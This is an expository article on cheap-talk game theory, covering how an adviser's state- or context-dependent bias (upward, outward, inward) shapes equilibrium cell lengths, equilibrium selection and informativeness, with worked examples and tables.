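# Cheap talk when the adviser's bias varies with the state or the situation

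## The fixed-bias model, and what it means for a bias to vary

Cheap talk is communication that is free to send, binds nobody and can't be verified by an outside party. Economists model it as a game between an adviser (most papers say "sender") and a receiver. The adviser knows a fact that the receiver needs for a decision. The receiver hears the adviser's message and then makes the decision, which affects them both. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the adviser gathers information and recommends a tax policy to the president. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, uses the example of stock analysts during the dot-com bubble. Their firms wanted banking business from the companies they rated, so the analysts wanted investors to hold a stock somewhat longer than a well-informed investor would.

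Most of this work builds on the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). The adviser's interests differ from the receiver's, both parties know by how much, and the model predicts how much information still gets through. Most applications represent the conflict as a single constant, but real conflicts often vary. An analyst may have a strong reason to shade the rating of a failing company and no reason to shade that of a healthy one, or may have banking ties to some companies and not others. Working out the constant case first makes the effects of this variation easier to see.

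### The game with one fixed bias

The state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser sees it. The receiver chooses an action a, also a number. The receiver's loss is (a − θ)², so the receiver would like the action to equal the state. The adviser's loss is (a − θ − b)², so the adviser would like the action to be θ + b. The bias b is the gap between the two ideal actions and implies no error or prejudice on the adviser's part. The talk is called cheap because neither loss depends on the adviser's message.

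In equilibrium, each side does its best given what the other does. In every state, the adviser sends the message that leads to the action the adviser likes most among those that messages can bring about. The receiver uses Bayes' rule to infer which states could have led to the message and picks the best action for them, which under squared losses is their average. Crawford interprets sending a cheap-talk message as showing that the adviser prefers the response it will bring to every other available response.

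An equilibrium that economists call babbling exists whatever the bias. The receiver ignores everything the adviser says, so the adviser has no reason to make the messages track the state. Because the messages do not track the state, the receiver is right to ignore them. Acting on the prior alone, the receiver chooses 0.5 and has an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, find this equilibrium absurd when the parties share a language and have no reason to lie to each other, but rationality alone does not rule it out.

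Complete honesty, by contrast, breaks down for any positive b. If the receiver took every report at face value, the adviser would report θ + b instead of θ. Discounting the reports does not help. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a job applicant would like an employer to think her ability is a little higher than it is, and if the employer subtracts c from every claim, she adds c to hers. They say the mistake is to assume that a meaningful message must have a precise meaning. If the employer will only ever believe one of a few things about her, the smallest exaggeration available may be too large to be worth making, since she does not want a job far beyond her ability.

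Wolitzky's (2024) MIT slides on cheap talk, *Lecture 4*, show the same force when the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, full honesty fails, because an adviser who sees 0 would rather claim 1/4 and miss the ideal action by 1/16 than tell the truth and miss it by 3/16. With a small enough bias, honesty survives on this grid, because every lie would miss by more than the truth does. A finer grid makes smaller lies possible again. On a continuum of states, the messages themselves must be coarse enough to rule out small lies.

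### How long the cells are

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the states divide into adjoining ranges, called cells, and the message reveals only which cell the state lies in. A cell's length measures how vague the advice is there.

To find the lengths, take two neighbouring cells, one running from x to y and the next from y to z. A receiver who knows only the cell chooses its midpoint, so the two messages lead to the actions (x + y)/2 and (y + z)/2. At the boundary state y the adviser must be indifferent between them. If the adviser strictly preferred the higher action at y, the same would hold for states just below y, the adviser would send the higher message there too, and the boundary would not be at y. The adviser's ideal action at y is y + b, and with squared losses indifference means that this ideal lies exactly halfway between the two actions:

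y + b = ½ · [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b.

Each cell is longer than the one before it by 4b. The adviser is biased upward in every state, so the higher cell has to be long enough to deter the adviser from reporting a state just below a boundary as one just above it. The higher message then leads to an action too far above the one the adviser wants. Low reports can be precise because they go against the adviser's interest, while high reports, which the adviser would like to make anyway, are vague.

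The rule also caps the number of cells. If the lowest has length l, then N cells have lengths l, l + 4b, l + 8b and so on, and together they must fill the interval:

N·l + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since l must be positive, N cells are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The largest such N is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

When b = 0.04, the equilibrium has at most four cells. The required increases in cell length take up 2 · 4 · 3 · 0.04 = 0.96 of the interval with four cells, and would take up 1.6 with five. Dividing the remaining 0.04 equally among the four cells makes the lowest 0.010 long and the others 0.170, 0.330 and 0.490. The boundaries are therefore 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the four messages lead to the actions 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 and 0.755. At the boundary 0.18, the adviser would like 0.22, which is 0.125 away from both 0.095 and 0.345, so the adviser is indifferent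 between them. Although the bias is only 0.04, the receiver cannot tell apart any two states in the upper 49 per cent of the range.

### Which equilibrium to expect

With b = 0.04 there are also equilibria with three cells, two cells and one. The usual measure for comparing them is the residual variance, the receiver's average squared error about the state after hearing the message. It is 0.083 with one cell, 0.022 with two, 0.0135 with three and 0.0132 with four. As Wolitzky notes, the adviser's expected loss is the residual variance plus b², so before the state is known both parties rank the equilibria the same way and prefer the one with the most cells.

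Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not think that this settles the matter, because the adviser speaks after seeing the state, when the agreement may no longer hold. For example, an adviser with b = 0.04 who sees the state 0.46 wants exactly 0.5, the action that babbling produces. Their own test is that, in a plausible equilibrium, an adviser who sees the lowest state should not wish for a way to prove it. At state 0, the adviser in the example wants the action 0.04, and proving the state would bring the action 0, a miss of 0.04. The four-cell equilibrium gives 0.005, a miss of only 0.035, so the adviser does not want to prove the state. The three-cell equilibrium gives 0.087, a miss of 0.047, so the adviser does. Only the equilibrium with the most cells passes the test, and Chen and colleagues prove that this holds generally under a regularity condition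 that the uniform, squared-error case satisfies. They also show that equilibria which fail the test are eliminated if there is a small chance that the parties are honest and trusting, or if lying carries a small penalty, provided that higher states lead to higher messages and higher actions. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, reach the same kind of selection with a different argument. If strategies must be monotonic and a standard regularity condition holds, a single equilibrium survives the repeated deletion of dominated strategies, and players who keep adjusting to each other's last move converge to it. The usual practice of comparing biases by their most informative equilibrium therefore has decent support, and the figures below follow it.

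### A bias that depends on the state

In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) calls the constant b the "leading example". The general assumption is only that the adviser's ideal action exceeds the receiver's by at least some positive amount ε in every state, so the gap can be wider in some states than in others.

That minimum gap keeps the number of cells finite. Suppose that two different actions both occur in equilibrium. At some state in between, the adviser is indifferent; below that state the adviser prefers the lower action, and above it the higher. The adviser's ideal action at the indifferent state must lie between the two actions. So must the receiver's, because the receiver who takes the lower action knows that the state is no higher than the indifferent one, and the receiver who takes the higher action knows that it is no lower. These two ideals differ by at least ε, so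 the actions are at least ε apart, and an interval of length 1 has room for only finitely many. The argument no longer applies where the bias shrinks to zero or changes sign, as the biases in the next section do. Kono and Kandori (2021) found technical errors in the original proof of the theorem's existence part, gave a counterexample to the incorrect statements, and supplied a correct proof of the same theorem.

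Let the bias function b(θ) be the adviser's ideal action minus the receiver's in state θ. The derivation of the cell lengths goes through as before, except that the adviser's ideal at the boundary y is now y + b(y). The rule becomes:

next cell length = this cell length + 4b(θ), with θ at the boundary between them.

The size of the bias inside a cell does not affect the cell's boundaries, provided that the adviser's ideal action θ + b(θ) still rises with the state. This condition ensures that an adviser who is indifferent between two messages at a boundary prefers, on either side of it, the message for the cell that contains the state.

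Suppose b(θ) = 0.01 + 0.1θ, so that the disagreement grows from 0.01 at the bottom of the range to 0.11 at the top. The cells can be computed upward from a trial first cell, which is adjusted until they fill the interval exactly. This gives five cells, of lengths 0.019, 0.066, 0.140, 0.269 and 0.507, and a residual variance of 0.0127. The average bias is 0.06, but a constant bias of 0.06 allows only three cells and leaves a residual variance of 0.0189. The average of a varying bias can therefore be a poor guide to how much information the adviser conveys.

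Variation in the bias can also make the adviser and the receiver disagree about which equilibrium is better. When the bias is linear in θ with slope k, the part of the adviser's expected loss that depends on the advice is the residual variance multiplied by 1 + 2k. If the bias rises with the state, the adviser values precise communication more than the receiver does. If k is below −½, the multiplier is negative, and the adviser would be better off, on average, with a less informed receiver.

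### A bias that depends on a context both sides can see

A bias can also vary with the context, meaning some feature of the situation such as the topic or the stakes. The analyst with banking ties to some companies and not to others has a context-dependent bias, and if the ties are public, the investor knows which bias applies to each rating. When the bias depends on the state, only the adviser knows the size of the disagreement. The problem is different again when the receiver cannot tell which bias the adviser has, since a good record can then make a false report more credible.

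In the model as Chen and colleagues state it, everything about the game except the state is common knowledge. If both parties can see the context, they therefore both know its bias, and each context is a separate game with its own cells. The receiver interprets the same words differently in different contexts, and a large conflict of interest in one context does not make the advice in another less informative. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several values of the bias, with the square root of the residual variance as a rough measure of the receiver's typical error.

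| Bias in this context | Cells | Cell lengths, lowest to highest | Residual variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 up to 0.263, each 0.04 longer than the one before | 0.0033 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.170, 0.330, 0.490 | 0.013 | 0.11 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.29 |

Informative advice becomes impossible well before the two parties' interests become opposed. At b = 0.25 the adviser still wants a higher action in a higher state, yet no message can convey any information. The adviser would still rather the receiver match the state exactly than guess blindly. Their expected loss would be b² if they told the truth and were believed, against b² + 0.083 under babbling. Both parties would gain if the adviser could commit to telling the truth beforehand, but cheap talk offers no way to do that.

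The receiver is not deceived in such a context. In equilibrium, as Crawford explains, the receiver anticipates any lie and sees through it, and the vagueness is a by-product of the adviser's incentive to lie. The receiver's action is always the average of the states consistent with the message, so it is neither too high nor too low on average, whatever the bias. In the worst context the receiver learns nothing and acts on 0.5, as if there were no adviser. The receiver avoids being misled only because they know how large the bias is and allow for it.

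A rare situation with a large bias can account for much of the receiver's expected loss. Suppose that 19 situations in 20 have a bias of 0.01 and the remaining one has a bias of 0.25, and that everyone can tell which is which. The average residual variance over all 20 is about 0.0073, less than a tenth of what the receiver would face with no adviser. More than half of that average comes from the one situation in which the adviser says nothing useful. If higher stakes multiply both parties' losses by the same factor, they increase the loss from each error but do not change the cells, because the adviser at a boundary is still indifferent between the same two actions. If the situation with the large bias also has ten times the stakes, it accounts for about 93 per cent of the receiver's expected loss.

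## Which way the disagreement runs: upward, outward and inward bias

Each cell differs in length from the one below it by 4b(θ), evaluated at the boundary between them, so cells can shrink as well as grow if the bias changes sign. The number of messages possible in equilibrium, and where they are vague, therefore depends on the direction of the bias as well as its size.

### Sorting biases by their ends

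Gordon's *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (2011) classifies biases by comparing the adviser's ideal action with the receiver's. The bias is upward if the adviser's ideal is higher in every state, and downward if it is lower in every state. The other two classes depend only on the lowest and highest states. The bias is outward if the adviser's ideal is no higher than the receiver's at the lowest state and no lower at the highest. It is inward if the adviser's ideal is strictly higher at the lowest state and strictly lower at the highest. For example, a campaigner who wants a forceful response to both good and bad news has an outward bias, while a middle manager who wants head office to avoid drastic action has an inward bias.

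Gordon's unpublished 2010 paper, *On Infinite Cheap Talk Equilibria*, proves that equilibria exist either for every number of cells from one up to some maximum, or for every number of cells without limit. There is a maximum when the bias is upward or downward, and no maximum when it is outward.

The argument starts from any equilibrium and adds one message, which the receiver would understand as "the state is the highest possible". If the adviser's ideal action at the top is at least as high as the receiver's, an adviser who sees the highest state, or one slightly below it, prefers this message to the one that covers the whole top cell. The extra message therefore gets its own cell, and the other boundaries move down. When the bias is upward everywhere, this shrinks the lowest cell, and if the equilibrium already has the maximum number of cells, the lowest message falls out of use. When the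 bias is outward, an adviser who sees the lowest state wants an action at least as low as the receiver does, and so keeps using the lowest message. The equilibrium gains a cell, and the same argument applies to the new equilibrium, so the number of cells has no upper limit.

An inward bias can fit either pattern, because the definition fixes the bias only at the ends of the range. If b(θ) passes from negative to positive at an agreement point inside the range, cells can accumulate around that point, as in the next example. The inward case worked out further below has no such point, and its number of cells is bounded.

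### Outward bias: fine detail near agreement, one message for the extremes

Suppose the state θ is uniform on −1 to 1, the adviser's ideal action is θ and the receiver's is 0.75θ. The receiver wants to respond to the state, but less strongly than the adviser does. They agree when θ is 0, and the gap between their ideal actions, 0.25|θ|, widens towards both ends.

A receiver who knows only that the state lies between x and y takes the action 0.75(x + y)/2. As before, the adviser's ideal at the boundary y lies halfway between the two actions on offer:

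y = ½ · [0.75(x + y)/2 + 0.75(y + z)/2].

Multiplying out gives

z = (10/3)y − x.

If x is a third of y, then z is 3y, so boundaries that triple at each step satisfy the condition. Counting inwards from 1, the boundaries are 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, with mirror images on the negative side. On the positive side, the cells have lengths 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on, and their messages lead to the actions 1/2, 1/6, 1/18 and so on. At the boundary 1/3, the adviser wants the action 1/3, which is halfway between 1/2 and 1/6.

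This equilibrium has infinitely many cells, and the advice becomes arbitrarily precise near 0. But on each side of 0, the most extreme two thirds of states share one message. A receiver who hears the message for the positive side cannot tell 0.34 from 1, and takes the action 0.5 in both cases. A receiver who knew the state would choose about 0.26 at 0.34 and 0.75 at 1.

Equilibria with a finite number of cells exist too, exactly one of each size in this example. The same recursion gives their boundaries.

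| Number of cells | Outermost boundary on each side | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.3333 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0833 |
| 3 | 0.231 | 0.0420 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.0308 |
| 6 | 0.330 | 0.0262 |
| Infinitely many | 0.333 | 0.0256 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few cells. Later cells subdivide states near 0, where the receiver already made only small errors, and they push the outermost boundary towards 1/3 but never past it. With infinitely many cells, the two outermost cells account for 96 per cent of the residual variance. The number of messages is therefore a poor guide to the quality of advice under an outward bias, and no guide to its quality at the extremes.

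The pattern holds for milder disagreement. When the receiver's ideal is the state itself and the bias is k times the distance from the agreement point, each boundary is r times as far from that point as the one before it, where r + 1/r = 2 + 4k. Dividing every action by 0.75 puts the example above in this form, with k = 1/3 and r = 3. If k is 0.04, r is about 1.49, and the outermost message on each side still covers about the most extreme third of that side. The cells widen in proportion to the distance from agreement because the sender's incentive to exaggerate grows with that distance.

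### Inward bias: vague where interests coincide

Now let the state be uniform on 0 to 1, the receiver's ideal be θ and the bias be b(θ) = 0.04(0.5 − θ). The adviser wants an action 0.02 higher than the receiver does at the bottom of the range and 0.02 lower at the top. At 0.5 they agree. The rule for cell lengths becomes

next cell length = this cell length + 0.16(0.5 − θ), with θ at the boundary.

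Cells get longer up to 0.5 and shorter after it. The equilibrium with the most cells has eight, of lengths 0.032, 0.107, 0.165, 0.196, 0.196, 0.165, 0.107 and 0.032. The first boundary, at 0.032, is 0.468 below 0.5, so the second cell is longer than the first by 0.16 × 0.468, or 0.075, which makes its length 0.107.

In an equilibrium with N cells, the rule puts boundary k at 0.5 + C·sin(φ(k − N/2)), where cos φ = 0.92, so φ is about 0.403, and C is set so that the last boundary equals 1. The boundaries must keep rising from 0 to 1, but the sine curve turns down too early unless (N − 1)φ is less than π, so there can be at most eight cells. The outward case had no such limit because its boundaries grow geometrically.

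The two longest cells meet at 0.5, the only state at which the adviser and the receiver want the same action. Messages from these cells lead to the actions 0.402 and 0.598, so no message leads to 0.5, even when the adviser sees exactly that state.

Under an inward bias, the cells near the agreement point at 0.5 must be long, even though the bias there is close to zero. The bias at a boundary determines only the difference in length between the two neighbouring cells. Neighbouring cells near 0.5 therefore have nearly the same length, but that length depends on the rest of the range. Cells must get shorter moving outwards from 0.5, so if the central cells were short, the lengths would fall to zero before the cells reached the ends of the range. Under an outward bias, the lengths increase away from 0.5, so the central cells can be arbitrarily small.

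An adviser with an inward bias is tempted to make every state sound closer to the middle than it is. If a message meant "almost exactly 0.5", advisers who saw states some way off on either side would also send it, so it could not keep that precise meaning. Extreme reports go against the adviser's inclination, so the receiver can take them nearly at face value, and the cell at each end is only 0.032 long.

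The average size of this inward bias is 0.01, so it is comparable with a constant bias of 0.01 and with the reversed bias 0.04(θ − 0.5), which equals the inward bias in size at every state.

| Bias | Most cells | Longest cell | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, constant 0.01 | 7 | 0.263, at the top | 0.0033 |
| Inward, 0.04(0.5 − θ) | 8 | 0.196, on each side of 0.5 | 0.0022 |
| Outward, 0.04(θ − 0.5) | Infinitely many | 0.164, at each end | 0.0011 |

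When the disagreement is the same size in every state, switching its direction from inward to outward halves the receiver's average squared error here. The switch also moves the vagueness from the middle of the range to the ends, so a receiver who mostly needs to know about extremes might prefer the inward adviser despite the larger average error.

### When the adviser would rather not be asked

Gordon treats the inward example as one member of a family in which the adviser's ideal action is (1 − 2d)θ + d, where d is the size of the disagreement at each end of the range. The case above has d = 0.02. As d grows, the largest possible number of cells falls to three for d between 1/8 and 1/4, and to two for d between 1/4 and 1/2. It never falls to one because, by symmetry, an adviser who sees exactly 0.5 is always indifferent between a message for the lower half and a message for the upper half.

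As the previous section noted, an adviser whose bias falls steeply enough with the state is better off with a less informed receiver. When d = 0.3, the adviser's ideal action is 0.4θ + 0.3, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7 in every state. If the receiver learns which half the state lies in, the receiver's expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.021, but the adviser's rises from 0.013 to 0.026. Without advice, the receiver chooses 0.5, which is never more than 0.2 from the adviser's ideal. With advice, the receiver chooses 0.25 or 0.75, and both are more extreme than the adviser wants in any state.

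Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, found that when the parties disagree enough, communication benefits the decision maker but leaves the informed party worse off. This holds whether or not the decision maker can commit in advance to a rule for responding to messages. Earlier results had suggested that both parties would agree to introduce communication. Melumad and Shibano suggest that their finding may explain why laws and regulations limit what decision makers may ask, and why some parties try to avoid talking beforehand.

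In the linear family above, the split begins at d = 1/4, where the slope of the bias reaches −½. The two-cell equilibrium still exists beyond that point. An adviser who could refuse to talk before learning the state would do so, but once the conversation has started, the receiver interprets silence as just another message.

### An adviser whose ideal action never moves

As d approaches 1/2, the adviser's ideal action stops responding to the state and settles at 0.5, which is the most extreme inward bias. The actions 0.25 and 0.75 are then both 0.25 away from the adviser's ideal in every state, so the adviser is indifferent between the messages that lead to them. Truthfully reporting which half the state lies in is therefore an equilibrium. The receiver can never take more than two different actions, because only two can be equally far from 0.5.

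An adviser with a fixed goal does not always have an inward bias. An adviser who wanted the action to be 1 in every state would have an upward bias in every state except the highest, and could convey no information in this model. Of any two actions between 0 and 1, the higher is closer to 1, so the adviser would always send the message that led to the higher action.

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study advisers with fixed goals in general, such as salespeople who want to sell whatever carries the higher commission, politicians who want to win elections and lawyers who want favourable rulings. In equilibrium, every message such an adviser uses must yield the same expected payoff, or the adviser would drop the worse ones. They show how the adviser can meet this condition by weakening the messages that serve the adviser best.

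In their opening example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other bad. Each is equally likely to be the good one beforehand, and only the think tank knows which it is. The lawmaker adopts a reform if the probability that it is good exceeds 3/4, is indifferent at exactly 3/4, and otherwise keeps the status quo. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 from the second reform, 1 from the first and 0 from the status quo, whichever reform is good.

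Honest recommendations would not last, because the think tank would always recommend the second reform if the lawmaker trusted it. In the equilibrium that Lipnowski and Ravid construct, the think tank recommends the second reform whenever it is good, and a third of the time when it is bad. After that recommendation, the lawmaker believes the second reform is good with probability 3/4, is indifferent about adopting it, and does so half the time. After a recommendation of the first reform, the lawmaker is certain that it is good and adopts it. Both recommendations are worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to deviate.

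Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2024), in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, use payoffs that fit the example, giving the lawmaker 3 for the status quo, 4 for the good reform and 0 for the bad one. The lawmaker's expected payoff is then 3 without advice, 3⅓ in the equilibrium and 4 with full information. The whole gain comes from the recommendation that the think tank likes less, because a recommendation of the second reform leaves the lawmaker no better off than keeping the status quo.

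The think tank is also worse off because it cannot commit. If it could bind itself to the same pattern of recommendations, and the lawmaker adopted the second reform whenever indifferent, the think tank's expected payoff would be 5/3 instead of 1. Without a binding promise, the think tank would recommend the second reform every time if the lawmaker responded this way.

A broker who earns a fee on every trade gives similarly coarse advice. The broker wants large trades in either direction, unlike an adviser who prefers moderation, but again does not care about the state itself. Lipnowski and Ravid assume that the investor's current holding is right on average. In the equilibrium that is best for both sides, the broker reveals only whether the holding should be above or below a cutoff, and the cutoff does not depend on the fee. A lower fee leaves the investor better off because the investor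 pays less for the same information.

Advice that rests on the adviser's indifference between messages looks fragile, since a slight preference could tip the adviser towards one of them. As Steg and colleagues put it in *Robust Communication* (2025), such an adviser has no incentive for "honesty". For games with two states, they work out which equilibria with an indifferent adviser survive when the adviser's preferences depend a little on the state. They call an equilibrium robust if, arbitrarily close to the original preferences, there is a range of preferences that support nearly the same equilibrium.

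In the think-tank example, equilibria can give the think tank any payoff from 0 to 1, but only 0 and 1 are robust. For a payoff strictly in between, both recommendations must leave the lawmaker unsure, so the think tank must send both in each state and be indifferent between them in each state. The lawmaker has only three options to mix between, too few to keep the think tank indifferent in both states once its preferences differ between them. The equilibrium with payoff 1 requires indifference only when the first reform is good, because only then does the think tank send both recommendations. When the second reform is good, the think tank always recommends it, so it only has to like doing so at least as much as recommending the first.

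Suppose the second reform is worth 2 to the think tank when that reform is bad and 2.1 when it is good. The equilibrium holds, because when the second reform is good, recommending it yields 1.05 and recommending the first yields 1. If the second reform is worth only 1.9 when it is good, recommending it yields 0.95, so the think tank switches to the first and the equilibrium collapses. The advice survives or fails depending on whether the think tank's small leanings happen to agree with the lawmaker's interests. The same is true of the adviser who always wants 0.5. If that ideal rises slightly with the state, the two halves remain an equilibrium, but if it falls slightly, the adviser reverses the messages and they lose their meaning.

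Steg and colleagues prove that, with two states, some robust equilibrium always gives the adviser their best payoff. They have no proof for more than two states, but found no counterexample among the three-state games they tried. If an equilibrium has to survive every small change in preferences, the adviser can get only payoffs that were already available without communication.

Other changes to the model give different results. Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023), in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, give the receiver some private information and find that the adviser's best equilibrium is robust only if it reveals nothing or sometimes reveals a state completely, as the think tank does when it recommends the first reform. Steg and colleagues also cite Diehl and Kuzmics (2021), who make the receiver slightly unsure of the adviser's preferences, which still do not depend on the state.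 No informative equilibrium survives in the multidimensional games that Diehl and Kuzmics studied. An adviser with a fixed goal can therefore convey information, but this requires more restrictive conditions than when the adviser's goal depends on the state.

### Which equilibrium to expect

The previous section's arguments for the equilibrium with the most cells apply to an upward bias and do not carry over unchanged to other biases. The test proposed by Chen and colleagues concerns the adviser whom no other adviser wants to imitate. Under an upward bias, this is the adviser at the lowest state. Under an inward bias there are two candidates, one at each end, and Gordon notes that in some games one of them wants to prove the state in every equilibrium. In the worked inward case, the equilibria with seven and eight cells pass the test at both ends, and the one with six cells fails at both.

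Gordon's own test uses a learning process that starts near an equilibrium, with the receiver or the adviser slightly mistaken about the boundaries. In each round, each side plays its best response to what the other did in the previous round. The equilibrium is stable if this process returns to it from every starting point close enough, including those in which an unused message has appeared at one end of the range. For an upward bias, the test confirms the usual choice of equilibrium.

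Under an outward bias, no equilibrium with a finite number of cells is stable. In the outward example, the two-cell equilibrium splits the states at 0 and leads to the actions −0.375 and 0.375. Suppose the adviser can also send a third message, which the receiver takes to mean that the state is 1 and answers with the action 0.75. The adviser prefers this message whenever the state is above 0.5625. After further rounds of adjustment, play settles on the three-cell equilibrium with boundaries at −0.231 and 0.231, which a fourth message would destabilise in the same way. Gordon defines stability only for finite equilibria and leaves open which infinite equilibrium to choose.

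Gordon and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for monotonic strategies and a fixed stock of messages. Under an outward bias, some order of deleting dominated strategies leaves every message in use, which eliminates babbling. It is therefore reasonable to expect the parties to use about as many distinctions as their language provides. In the example, four cells come close to the limit, so the receiver loses little if the language has few messages.

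Gordon proves that, apart from knife-edge cases, exactly one equilibrium is stable when the bias is inward, the number of cells is bounded, and there is at most one equilibrium with each number of cells. The stable equilibrium has either the largest possible number of cells or one fewer. In games that are symmetric about the middle state, it always has one fewer.

The case d = 0.3 shows why. Its two-cell equilibrium has a boundary at 0.5. If the receiver believes that the boundary is at 0.51, the two messages lead to the actions 0.255 and 0.755, with a midpoint of 0.505. The adviser's ideal action, 0.4θ + 0.3, equals this midpoint at θ = 0.5125, so the true boundary is further from 0.5 than the receiver believed. Each round of adjustment enlarges the error by a quarter, until the adviser sends the same message in every state. Gordon finds that for any d between 1/4 and 1/2 the only stable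 equilibrium is babbling, although an informative one exists. In this range, the adviser is also better off with an uninformed receiver.

With d = 0.02, the stable equilibrium has seven cells, of lengths 0.072, 0.140, 0.186, 0.203, 0.186, 0.140 and 0.072. It is only slightly more stable than the eight-cell equilibrium. If all the boundaries of the eight-cell equilibrium shift a little in the same direction, the error grows by about 0.2 per cent a round, so it takes more than 300 rounds to double. In the seven-cell equilibrium, the corresponding error shrinks by about 1 per cent a round. A receiver would scarcely notice the difference, since the residual variance is 0.0023 with seven cells and 0.0022 with eight. In the seven-cell equilibrium, an adviser who sees 0.5 can send a message that leads to the action 0.5, but advisers send that same message for every state from 0.399 to 0.601.

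## How disagreement in one range of cases blurs advice in another

In the inward example, the length of the cells around 0.5 depended on the bias in the rest of the range. When the bias is small, there are many short cells, and a simple formula gives how much the bias in one range lengthens the cells elsewhere.

### A running total of disagreement

Suppose that a cell has length ℓ and the next has length ℓ + 4b. The square of the length then grows by

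(ℓ + 4b)² − ℓ² = 8bℓ + 16b².

If b is small compared with ℓ, the last term hardly matters. Moving from one cell to the next covers a distance of about ℓ, and ℓ² grows by about 8bℓ over that distance. When all states are equally likely, ℓ² therefore rises with the state at the rate 8b(θ).

The fixed-bias case provides a check on the approximation. With a constant upward bias b, the cells are shortest at the bottom, so ℓ² starts near zero there and equals 8bθ at state θ. A short interval of width w contains w/ℓ cells, and summing these from 0 to 1 gives 1/√(2b) cells. The exact maximum number of cells approaches the same value as b shrinks. At b = 0.01, the approximation gives 7.07 cells and the exact answer is 7. The average squared error within a cell is ℓ²/12, and averaging this over all states gives a residual variance of about b/3.

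If the bias changes sign, the squared cell length ℓ² rises with the state where the bias is upward and falls where it is downward, but it can never be negative. The shortest possible cells follow from the running total of 8b(θ) from the bottom of the range, with downward bias counted as negative. At each state, their ℓ² equals the running total minus its lowest value anywhere in the range.

Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, proves a general version of this result. He fixes the shape of the bias function, multiplies it by a factor β, and lets β shrink to zero. In efficient equilibria, meaning those for which no other equilibrium is better for both parties, ℓ²/β converges at every state to the value the formula gives. Dilmé calls the state where the formula gives a length of zero the communicable state. It can be the bottom of the range, the top,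 or an agreement point from which the bias points outward, but never an agreement point towards which the bias points.

The theorem requires a continuous bias function with at most countably many zeros, and an ideal action for the adviser that rises with the state. It describes a limit, so it doesn't determine how small the bias must be for the formula to be accurate, but the biases from the earlier examples give some idea. For each, the table compares the exact equilibrium with the most cells (infinitely many for the outward bias) to the formula's cell length at the middle of the longest cell.

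| Bias | Longest cell, exact | Longest cell, formula | Residual variance, exact | Residual variance, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.263 | 0.264 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 0.490 | 0.492 | 0.0132 | 0.0133 |
| Inward, 0.04(0.5 − θ) | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| Outward, 0.04(θ − 0.5) | 0.164 | 0.167 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 0.01 + 0.1θ | 0.507 | 0.532 | 0.0127 | 0.0144 |
| 0.12 | 0.740 | 0.778 | 0.035 | 0.040 |

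The formula works well even with only four cells. But at b = 0.12 it overstates the residual variance by about an eighth, and at b = 0.25 it gives a cell length of 1.41 at the top of a range of length 1.

Dilmé also shows that when the bias is small, the adviser and the receiver have the same expected loss to a first approximation. Both therefore gain from shorter cells, which is not the case under the steep inward biases of the previous section.

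### Vague advice where interests agree

Suppose the adviser has an upward bias of 0.005 in the lowest fifth of states and no bias in the rest. The running total rises to 8 × 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.008 at state 0.2 and stays there. The formula therefore gives cells of length √0.008, about 0.09, throughout the upper four fifths of the range, even though the two parties want the same thing there.

The cell-length rule applies directly to this case. Dilmé's theorem does not cover it, because the bias jumps at 0.2 and is zero over a whole range. The equilibrium with the most cells has fourteen. The first four have lengths 0.006, 0.026, 0.046 and 0.066, and the other ten, which cover every state above 0.143, are each 0.086 long. The adviser's ideal action dips slightly at 0.2, where the bias disappears, but no boundary is close enough for this to matter.

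About 89 per cent of the receiver's expected loss comes from states where there is no disagreement. The bias averages only 0.001 over the whole range. A constant bias of that size would leave a residual variance of about 0.00033, compared with 0.00056 here.

An adviser who sees 0.6 and shares the receiver's interests there still cannot credibly report exactly 0.6, because of a problem that starts in lower states. The cell from 0.143 to 0.229 leads to the action 0.186. Suppose the receiver also took an exact report of 0.229 at face value. An unbiased adviser who saw 0.220 would send that report, because the resulting action would miss the ideal by 0.009 instead of 0.034. The report would then no longer mean 0.229. To prevent this, the cell above 0.229 must be as long as the cell below it, and the same reasoning applies at every higher boundary. Dilmé makes the general point that neighbouring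 states need similar precision, or the adviser would send the precise message instead of the vague one.

If the same upward bias applies instead to the top fifth of states, the running total stays at zero up to 0.8, so the adviser can report every state below 0.8 exactly. Above 0.8 there are four cells, of lengths 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, which happen to fill the top fifth. With slightly different numbers they would not fit, and the adviser would report the lower states in very short cells instead of exactly. The residual variance is 0.00007, less than an eighth of its value when the bias affected the lowest fifth.

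Vagueness therefore spreads in the direction of the bias, to higher states if the bias is upward and to lower ones if it is downward. A downward bias of 0.005 in the top fifth of states would blur advice about all lower states, while the same bias in the lowest fifth would leave advice about all higher states exact. The effect depends on the width of the biased range as well as the size of the bias, so even a large bias in one isolated state adds almost nothing to the total.

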